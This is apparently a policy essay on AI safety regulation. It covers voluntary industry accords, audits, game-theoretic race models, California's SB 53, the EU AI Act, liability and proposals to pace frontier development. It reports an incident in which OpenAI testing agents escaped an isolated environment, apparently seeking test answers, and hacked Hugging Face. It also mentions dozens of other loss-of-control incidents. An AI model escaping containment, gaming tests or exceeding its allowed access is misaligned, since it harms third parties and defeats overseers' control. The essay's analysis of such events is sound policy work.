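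The government argues that the industry can police itself and that this protects the public without new rules. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "a form of protection", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but didn't say who would be on it or what powers it would have. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported.

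The companies themselves made a more modest argument. Zuckerberg said the aim was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended, and he called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei also called it a start. Getting six fierce competitors to accept the same list is an achievement, since a company is less likely to resent the cost of audits if its rivals pay too. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, saw the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, although it left other questions open.

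In a Brookings Institution commentary, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai pointed out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the audits, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

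Letting each company decide how much time and access its auditor gets also weakens the accord as a common rule. If one company gives its auditor three months and access to everything, and another allows two weeks and a short list of questions, both have complied, but the second can release its model sooner. Competition could then push all six companies towards the narrowest audit that still looks respectable.

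Gan's objection would apply even if every audit were excellent. The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before the accord. In his model, the accord therefore doesn't slow the race.

That doesn't make the audits useless, because they can still lower the risk if they lead companies to put more effort into safety. In the model, half of what labs learn about safety comes without any dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute they spend on it. Suppose audits led every lab to raise that share from 5 per cent to 11.25 per cent. Learning would then run at

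0.5 + 0.5 × √(11.25/5) = 1.25

times its old speed. This is the same improvement as in Gan's test of more productive safety research, where the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 66 per cent even though the labs sped up in response. A fall of 9 points would be well worth having, but it depends on the audits changing what companies spend on safety. An audit that only confirmed that the existing controls were running would leave the chance at 75 per cent.

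### Can a weak audit be worse than none?

Some critics go further and argue that weak audits increase risk by reassuring people who ought to stay worried. Customers might trust a dangerous model more than they should, or politicians might decide that a law is no longer needed.

The claim that audits increase risk by giving false reassurance is much more plausible for weak audits than for audits in general. Suppose an audit catches 30 per cent of dangerous models and the company withholds them. The other 70 per cent are released with a favourable report. If the report persuades hospitals and banks to rely on these models more heavily, and each does 43 per cent more harm as a result, the audit has no net benefit (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1). If the audit had caught 80 per cent, each remaining model would have to do five times as much harm to cancel the benefit.

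Audits can change risk as much through their effect on legislation as they do directly. In a hypothetical case, the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent a year, weak audits reduce it to 1.8 per cent, and a good law would reduce it to 1 per cent. If the law arrives after three years, the annual risks over ten years add up to about 13 percentage points without the audits and 12.4 with them. A nine-month delay in passing the law would cancel that reduction, but if experience with audits helped legislators pass it a year earlier, the total would fall to 11.6.

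There is little evidence that any of this has happened. Desai knows the business, and her warning that customers may mistake a narrow report for a broad endorsement is sensible, but her example is hypothetical. The American public also showed little sign of complacency to begin with. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, reported by The Straits Times, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent said it would be good to slow AI development. The poll came before the accord, so it can't show whether the accord reassured anyone.

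The timing suggests that the accord may have delayed legislation. Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation for major developers after the meeting. An official who opposes a bill can now point to a signed agreement that covers some of the same issues. But Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules before anyone signed, so a law might not have come any sooner without the accord. If so, even a weak audit would be better than the alternative, which was no new rules.

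There is more evidence for the more hopeful view, that voluntary practice builds skills and norms that legislators later adopt. Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. Companies can now use them to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and California requires large developers to publish one. Legislators probably would not have written those provisions in the same form if no company had tried the idea first. A company that makes a strong commitment also makes it harder for others to argue that the commitment is impractical.

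However, a law that builds on voluntary documents can have the same weaknesses. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. It would be hard to prove that a company violated a statement that it "may consider" a pause, so the prospect of fines gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

The skills are developing too, though slowly. Desai points to a joint service from the AICPA, the American accountants' association, and a body called AIUC. The service combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. In September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of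 Google DeepMind, proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is private, but American brokers can't simply opt out, and it can fine or expel them. An AI version would need similar powers to be much stronger than the accord.

Some of the danger of false assurance would be easy to remove. Desai wants every report to state its scope, limitations and main findings, and auditors to disclose their commercial ties to the developer before they start. A customer who reads on the first page that the auditor did not test for biological misuse is much less likely to assume that the model is safe in that respect. These disclosures wouldn't stop a politician from citing the accord as an argument against a law. A fixed date for reviewing whether the companies had kept their promises would make that argument harder to sustain, because legislators could look at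 the results.

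## When does binding regulation lower risk, and when does it backfire?

A binding rule doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, so it avoids the main weakness of the White House accord. But if legislators place a weak rule on the wrong company, another company may do less safety work, and the finished product can end up more dangerous than with no rule.

### A weak rule on the wrong company

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulation could backfire when two companies work on the same product in turn. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can pay to make the product safer. A safer product earns more, and the companies share the revenue.

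In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at 0. The developer raises it to β₀ and the specialist raises it further, to β₁. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue of r, and the developer gets a share δ of it. Costs rise with the square of the work each company does, so the profits are:

- Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose r is 2, both cost coefficients (c₀ and c₁) are 1, and the companies split the revenue equally whatever the rules are. Each company then receives 1 unit of revenue for every unit of final safety.

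1. Without rules, each company does safety work until a little more would cost more than it earns, which happens at 0.5. The developer does 0.5, the specialist adds 0.5, and final safety is 1.0. Each makes a profit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.
2. A regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to have safety of at least 0.9. The developer knows that the specialist must now reach 0.9 with or without its help. By doing nothing, the developer earns 0.9 at no cost, which beats 0.75. The specialist does all the work and keeps only 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. Final safety falls to 0.9.
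3. The regulator adds a floor of 0.5 for the developer, which can no longer leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist again adds 0.5, and final safety returns to 1.0.

The 0.9 rule does harm because it is slightly below what the companies were already achieving. A floor below 0.75 would change nothing, since the developer would lose money by relying on it. A floor of 1.0 or more can't make the product less safe, although it can take away the specialist's whole profit. (Above 4, neither company could make money and there would be no product.)

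| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | None | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With floors of 0.6 and 1.2, the product is safer and both companies earn more than they did without rules. A private promise wouldn't achieve this, because the specialist would gain by breaking it. Once the developer had done its 0.6, the specialist would earn 0.85 by adding only 0.5, compared with 0.84 for keeping its word. The developer would then be left with 0.74. The law lets each company rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

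The paper proves that in any game of this kind where both companies get some of the revenue, some safety floor imposed on the specialist alone will backfire. Such a floor always lies below the level of safety the companies would reach without rules, and the range of harmful floors is wider when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue. A pair of slightly higher floors, one for each company, always exists that improves safety and both companies' profits. In simulations of 49,686 games in which companies chose performance as well as safety, weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist again backfired.

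The proof covers a narrow class of games and applies better to everyday safety than to catastrophes. It assumes that a specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves undone, but a hospital software company probably can't remove a model's ability to help design a pathogen. It also assumes that customers pay for safety. If they didn't, the companies would do no safety work without a rule, so a weak rule couldn't reduce it. Regulators should therefore find out what developers already do before setting a minimum, and should be wary of regulating only the companies that use the developers' models.

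### Punishing careless developers

Even a rule aimed at the right companies has to give them a reason to obey it. In the race that Han and colleagues modelled, careless developers move s times as fast as careful ones but risk a setback in which they lose everything. When the prize for winning is large and near, everyone is better off being careful if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, but developers tend to choose care only if it is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because, when each faces one careful and one careless rival, a careless developer wins three times as much as a careful one (a whole prize plus a half share, against a half share).

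At s = 1.5, these formulas give the 33 and 78 per cent thresholds between which regulation helps. If carelessness tripled a developer's speed, the thresholds would be 67 and 89 per cent.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, add developers that punish rivals for being careless. A punisher slows the rival down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but also loses some speed itself. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is doing best.

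Punishment severe enough to stop a careless rival completely gives punishers the advantage throughout the range where regulation is needed, even if they also stop themselves. Milder punishment helps in only part of that range. But when punishing slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses fast development below the 33 per cent threshold, where, in the model, speed is better for everyone.

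Rewards for careful developers avoid this problem, since they speed up careful teams without slowing anyone else. But where regulation is needed, rewards usually reduce carelessness less than punishment does. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

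A third approach is to punish only developers that break a promise they chose to make. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) finds that this greatly reduces carelessness where rules are needed, without restricting fast, beneficial work where they aren't. The model assumes a clear promise to act safely, so the result offers little reassurance when a company can satisfy its own framework by "considering" a pause.

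In these models, over-regulation means lost benefits rather than a higher risk of catastrophe. The models also leave out harm to people outside the race. Blanket sanctions may well be wasteful when the danger is low, but the models don't show that sanctions make AI more dangerous.

The models give a reason to doubt small fines. Han and colleagues find that in a short race, it makes little difference if careless developers are sometimes caught and lose that round's income, because the final prize is so much larger. Only changes in speed matter much. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models developers and the users who decide whether to monitor them, also finds that weak enforcement lets unsafe development persist or even dominate. Users can help, but *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) reports an earlier finding that development was safe only when users based their trust in developers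 on how effective the regulators were.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the best-documented test of a binding law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stronger bill, SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which critics called technically infeasible, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

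The law has three main duties:

- Developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- The same companies must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The default is every three months, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains.
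- All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The companies choose what goes in their frameworks. They have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard for how well they must manage them. The largest fine, $1 million per violation, is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and far less for OpenAI or Google. If Han's models are right about short races, a fine of that size will rarely change a company's decision to hurry.

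SB 53, however, was mainly meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published about a year after the law passed, says the law trusts companies to design their own safeguards but gives the government ways to check their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step and notes that it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. It also says California needs better independent testing, fuller information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers now works at Anthropic and another at the emergency office that receives the incident reports, so the group knows the subject well but isn't entirely independent.

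Other states' decisions to copy SB 53 show that legislators like it, but not that it prevents accidents. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but incident reports and summaries of internal risk are confidential. The emergency office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year starting in 2027, but a rise in reports could reflect better monitoring rather than more dangerous models.

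### The attack that fell outside the reporting rule

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated. They escaped, apparently to look for the test answers, and gained access to five customer datasets. This was one of the clearest losses of control so far, but California said it didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's first AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

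The reporting rule mostly covers incidents that have already injured people or done damage. A regulator who wants to prevent a catastrophe also needs to hear about near misses, because there may have been dozens of warnings by the time a model has killed someone. A lower threshold would bring in more trivial reports for somebody to sort through, but that seems a small burden compared with missing an attack by hundreds of agents.

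The timing rule has a weakness too. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly will discover less and have less to report. For example, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, says OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

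In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by changing the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

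### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is stricter on paper. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give regulators technical documentation on request, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

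A provider that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, which a board would find much harder to ignore than a Californian penalty.

The Act also sets separate duties for companies that put AI into high-risk products, such as medical devices. Regulating both AI developers and the companies that use their models worked best in Laufer's model, provided that the developers' duties were demanding enough to stop them from passing work on to those companies.

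It is too early to judge the results of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models were due to begin only in August 2026, and four months is hardly enough time to investigate one company properly. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It will take longer still to separate the Act's effect from what companies were doing voluntarily or because of Californian law.

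### Regulating development itself

Many safety laws focus on product releases, but the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, therefore argue that legislators should oversee how companies train and test models, with science-based research protocols. They think that OpenAI could have contained its agents with better isolation and monitoring, but that no test environment will reliably hold a sufficiently capable model.

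California's government reached a similar view. In November 2026 it published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had taken advice from four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the proposals, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes the existing law.

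| | Existing California law | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own framework | The state sets a baseline for all |
| Outside checks | Voluntary audits by state-approved bodies | Compulsory testing during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reporting | Critical safety incidents only | A wider range of incidents |
| Emergency shutdown | No general power | Companies prepare shutdown procedures, and the state can order their use |
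| AI that designs its own successor | Summaries of internal risk | The state can cap its development and use |

Outside testers present during training could have asked, before the attack, why OpenAI's agents had so much freedom. The shutdown power might have helped less. If OpenAI didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it, the state government couldn't have ordered a shutdown in time. Continuous monitoring has to be in place before a shutdown power can help.

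These recommendations bind no one until legislators or officials act. California bills usually take effect the following January, and faster action needs something like a two-thirds vote or emergency powers. Moses notes that the US Justice Department also has a task force targeting California's AI laws. The dispute over how much evidence legislators should wait for could delay the proposals further.

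### Does regulation protect the largest companies?

Compliance has large fixed costs. If outside testing and monitoring cost $50 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 10 per cent of its revenue on them, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.25 per cent. Licensing could be even harder on newcomers, because a start-up would have to pay for a permit before it had anything to sell. Critics therefore say large companies support regulation to keep out competitors.

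OpenAI's request for more rules fits this suspicion. The company says its own new safeguards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Darren Kimura, an executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said that competitors may be less able than OpenAI to absorb such costs. The request also fits Laufer's more generous explanation, that a company may be willing to spend more on safety if its rivals have to do the same, and both explanations could be true.

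Legislators can use thresholds to limit the problem. SB 53's framework duty does not apply to companies below $500 million in revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the text of the law, acknowledges that smaller companies' models may need further legislation. But a small company with a very capable model can be as dangerous as a large one. A threshold based on what the model can do would deal with this better, though capability is harder to measure than revenue.

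There is some evidence that the industry has shaped the law towards weaker rules. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology companies' lobbying weakened SB 53 and that legislators traded away safety and liability provisions. This is a kind of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies influence the rules in their own favour. It is a reason to worry that a future licensing body would be too lenient with the companies it knows best.

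Even if licensing reduced the number of developers, total risk might not rise. In Gan's model, a race between two labs is considerably less dangerous than one between three. The harm would come from concentration of power, which the race models leave out, and from higher prices and fewer new ideas. Nobody has yet tried licensing for frontier models, so the size of these effects is a guess.

### Does regulation drive work abroad?

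Whether a rule that drives some research abroad is counterproductive depends on how much work moves. Suppose that a rule cuts the danger of work that stays by 20 per cent, while work that moves becomes 50 per cent more dangerous. If a share m of the work moves, the rule raises the total risk only when

0.5m > 0.2(1 − m)

which means that m has to be above about 29 per cent. The departure of one small laboratory wouldn't be enough, but the departure of a leading developer might be.

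There is little sign so far that regulation is driving AI companies out of California. OpenAI still has its headquarters in San Francisco, and in August it was asking the state for more rules. This is weak evidence, because SB 53 is easy to comply with and a company is unlikely to move its staff to avoid publishing a document.

A company also gains little by moving if the rule depends on where it sells. The AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever their developers trained them, so a developer can escape it only by giving up European customers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws too. This makes moving within the United States less useful.

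Rules on development are easier to avoid than rules on sales. California could inspect a training run in San Francisco, but a company might move that run to another state or country and still sell the finished model in California. The proposals that would have been most useful before the Hugging Face attack are therefore also the most likely to drive work away. A state could reduce the incentive to move by requiring developers to prove, before selling a model there, that they followed the same safety rules wherever they trained it.

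### Does regulation make companies more secretive?

If admitting a failure leads to fines and lawsuits, a company may investigate less, write less down or describe the failure as minor. To reduce this danger, SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The emergency office can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. This resembles the confidential channel in Ding's model. Customers and independent researchers, however, see only the annual summary.

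California's lawsuit against OpenAI offers some evidence of how much companies keep private. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had published only 27. If the allegations are true, the public knew about at most a third of the incidents, though the two counts may use different definitions of an incident.

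Legal powers can add to what a company discloses voluntarily. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, and the state now has a much longer list of incidents than the public did. This gap doesn't show that regulation made OpenAI more secretive, because there is no count from before SB 53 to compare it with.

Employees are another check on secrecy, since they often know about a failure before officials do. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. Broader protection would make a reporting duty harder to evade, with little added burden.

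### Liability as an alternative

Liability leaves a company to work out how to prevent harm, so a regulator doesn't have to choose the right safety test in advance and small companies don't have to pay for a permit. Liability can also cover cases that a specific statute misses. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It is asking for a court order to change the company's practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation, and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

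OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If that is true, it is a reason to regulate the other laboratories too, but a poor defence of weak safeguards. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

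The main limit of liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $2 billion, so it has too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the difference, but no insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes, and courts might not survive a large enough one.

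Liability can also work alongside audits. Under a recent Californian law, SB 813, developers can volunteer for an audit by a state-approved body. If someone later sues over harm from the model, the court can take the audit into account, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for approving auditors.

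## Does slowing AI development make it safer?

California's proposals and the EU's AI Act mostly govern how companies build and sell AI, but not how fast they do it. Slowing down could reduce risk more directly, because safety researchers, regulators and defenders would have more time before each new level of capability. Critics reply that people would waste the time, or that a more dangerous developer would use it to take the lead. Whether slowing down helps depends on what people do during the delay, and on whether one company, all companies or whole countries slow down.

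### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Over 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The signatories warned that laboratories had an incentive to cut corners on safety to release products sooner, but no major developer paused.

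Some critics thought a pause was unrealistic, and others thought it would make AI more dangerous. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the second case that September in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay arguing that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules, so careful developers would lose ground to careless ones. Safety researchers would be stuck with old models. Chips would also continue to accumulate, so developers could train far more powerful models almost as soon as the pause ended. Critics fear that this stock of computing power, known as a compute overhang, would turn gradual progress into a sudden jump.

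These are claims that a pause increases risk, not just that it fails to reduce it, so the size of each effect matters. For example, a pause could cause an overhang and still reduce risk overall.

### What a year's pause would buy

Gan built his model of the takeoff to study racing, but its equations can also roughly test the overhang argument. In the model, compute doubles every six months, whether or not anyone is training. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year.

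Critics of a pause are right that progress afterward would be abrupt. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months. If every lab pauses for a year at the start, the takeoff lasts about 11 months once they resume, so the pause delays the finish by about five months. After a three-year pause, the takeoff would last less than four months.

Abrupt progress after a pause is not necessarily more dangerous, because what people learn about safety during the pause makes every later model less dangerous. The table compares versions of a 12-month pause that all labs observe.

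| During the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| (No pause) | 75% |
| Compute stops growing, safety research continues as before | 40% |
| Compute keeps growing, safety research continues as before | 52% |
| Compute keeps growing, and labs move idle research compute into safety | 20% |
| Compute stops growing, safety research is half as productive | 57% |
| Compute stops growing, nobody learns anything about safety | 76% |

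Gan borrowed the 75 and 40 per cent figures as inputs, and the others come from running his equations on the same 12 months. The overhang cuts the pause's gain from 35 percentage points to 23, which is a serious loss but leaves most of the benefit.

The argument about access to models is a more serious objection. A pause in which safety researchers learned nothing would only prolong the danger. Gan assumes that a month of safety research is equally useful at every level of capability. If researchers learn much more from stronger models, an early pause helps less than the table suggests.

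That was a good argument in 2023. Nobody could have used GPT-4 to study agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. However, a six-month pause would only have postponed such research. The argument also supports pausing later more than never pausing, but waiting is also risky. Gan puts three-quarters of the danger in the second half of the capability range, which takes about three months to cross at full speed. A government that waited for the most informative models might have very little time to act.

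The main drawback of waiting is that people go without what AI could do in the meantime. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, even a short delay would lead to many deaths. The overhang reduces this harm, since in the model a 12-month pause postpones the finish by only five months.

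### When one company slows down alone

These figures may not hold for a company that slows down alone, because its rivals keep going. Gan models three labs, holding one at a low level of capability research and letting the other two choose their best response. When no lab is restrained in the model, all three put 50 per cent of their compute into capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

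| Slower lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one lab slows | Chance if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one lab limits itself, it achieves between 27 and 30 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. A fall of 18 percentage points in risk would be a remarkable result for one company. But the lab bears nearly all the losses from its restraint, while everyone shares the safety benefit. Under Gan's formula for the commercial prize, a lab that almost stops sees its chance of winning fall from one in three to about 1 per cent, and a lab that cuts its research share to 10 per cent has a chance of about 19 per cent.

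The rivals slow down a little because they have one fewer serious competitor to beat, so extra speed gains them less. But if the prize were less than three times what each lab would be worth without it, rivals would respond to a competitor's small slowdown by speeding up.

Gan treats all labs as equally dangerous, so his result doesn't directly test the fear that careless developers would replace careful ones. It does suggest that if one lab almost stopped, total risk would stay at 75 per cent only if each of its two rivals became about two-thirds more dangerous than the model predicts. This could happen if the careful lab's example had been keeping standards high across the industry. Nobody has measured whether any frontier developer has that much influence.

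A short pause to fix a specific fault has much smaller drawbacks. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI was launching new products again by the end of September.

### Could companies hold back together?

A common speed limit does far more good, but at the limit that is best for the three labs as a group, any one of them would gain by speeding up again. Gan therefore concludes that the labs would not keep a voluntary pledge on speed.

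*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, is more hopeful. In the paper, two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of their top speed. There is no danger while both firms' models stay at or below the level safety research has reached. If either firm's model goes above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits could happen at any moment. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

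Suppose that α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, and that the danger above the safety level is constant.

1. If both firms keep pace with safety instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5. They are better off pacing only if the rate of disaster is at least that high.
2. A leader that holds back while its rival runs at full speed gives up more, (1 − g)α = 1. It will do so only if the rate of disaster is above 1.

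When the danger is below 0.5, the firms race and no promise to pace lasts. Above 1, pacing is stable and all-out racing isn't. Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome is stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example in this range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race.

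Faster safety progress makes cooperation easier. If g rises to 0.9, the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that keep pace with safety then give up much less growth. But if AI capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leading firm in this model may race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth. Firms that intend to slow down therefore have a reason to do it early.

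Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where a firm sees its rival's models only after a delay, once the rival deploys them. A firm that breaks the agreement can then build a lead before anyone responds. Pacing fails at low danger and holds at high danger, regardless of the delay. In between, it holds only if the delay is short. With the numbers above, pacing can withstand a delay about seven times as long when the danger is 0.9 as when it is 0.6.

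AI companies have powerful models that their rivals can't see. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on models that OpenAI had not released. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness can make a close race more dangerous, so making everything public isn't an obvious remedy. An inspector could avoid the problems of both secrecy and openness by checking internal models and telling rivals only whether a company is keeping to the limit.

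It is hard to say which range the industry is in. The model has two firms that care only about their own profits, and nothing they do affects safety progress. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### The 2026 proposals

In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed it along with ordinary employees.

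The statement asks for a way to slow AI development, on the grounds that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that it does not ask for a pause. This request is much weaker than the 2023 letter's, which probably helped the statement win so many signatures inside the industry. OpenAI endorsed the idea too. In a response that *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces, the company said AI progress may at some point become so fast that the world will need to pace it.

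Barnett and Scher made a similar argument in 2025 for their "off switch". They think it could take decades of research before development could safely resume after a halt, but they argue that even people who don't want a halt should want the ability to stop. Building an off switch has a downside if governments have to monitor data centres, but it doesn't delay medical research until someone uses it.

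Amodei went further in September and called for an immediate slowdown. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, and promised that it would "still seem fast" after companies slowed down. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. A common limit would still reduce the risk whoever suggested it, but the leader's interest in a slowdown is a good reason for somebody else to set the limit.

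A limit also requires a way to measure what it limits. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and one that gives it 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

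Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that laboratories already calculate. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he raised serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks such as fixing a program. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

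If Kaplan is right, a limit on perplexity alone could be worse than no limit. Companies would put more effort into the kind of training it doesn't cover, and regulators would be reassured by a number that no longer tracked the danger. A rule could combine perplexity with tests of what models can do, or with a limit on research compute like the one in Gan's model. Either combination would be harder to game than perplexity alone, but inspectors would have more to check.

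### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also be breaking the law. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a court could see a joint pause as a cartel that keeps better products off the market. In June, Felstead (2026) raised this problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

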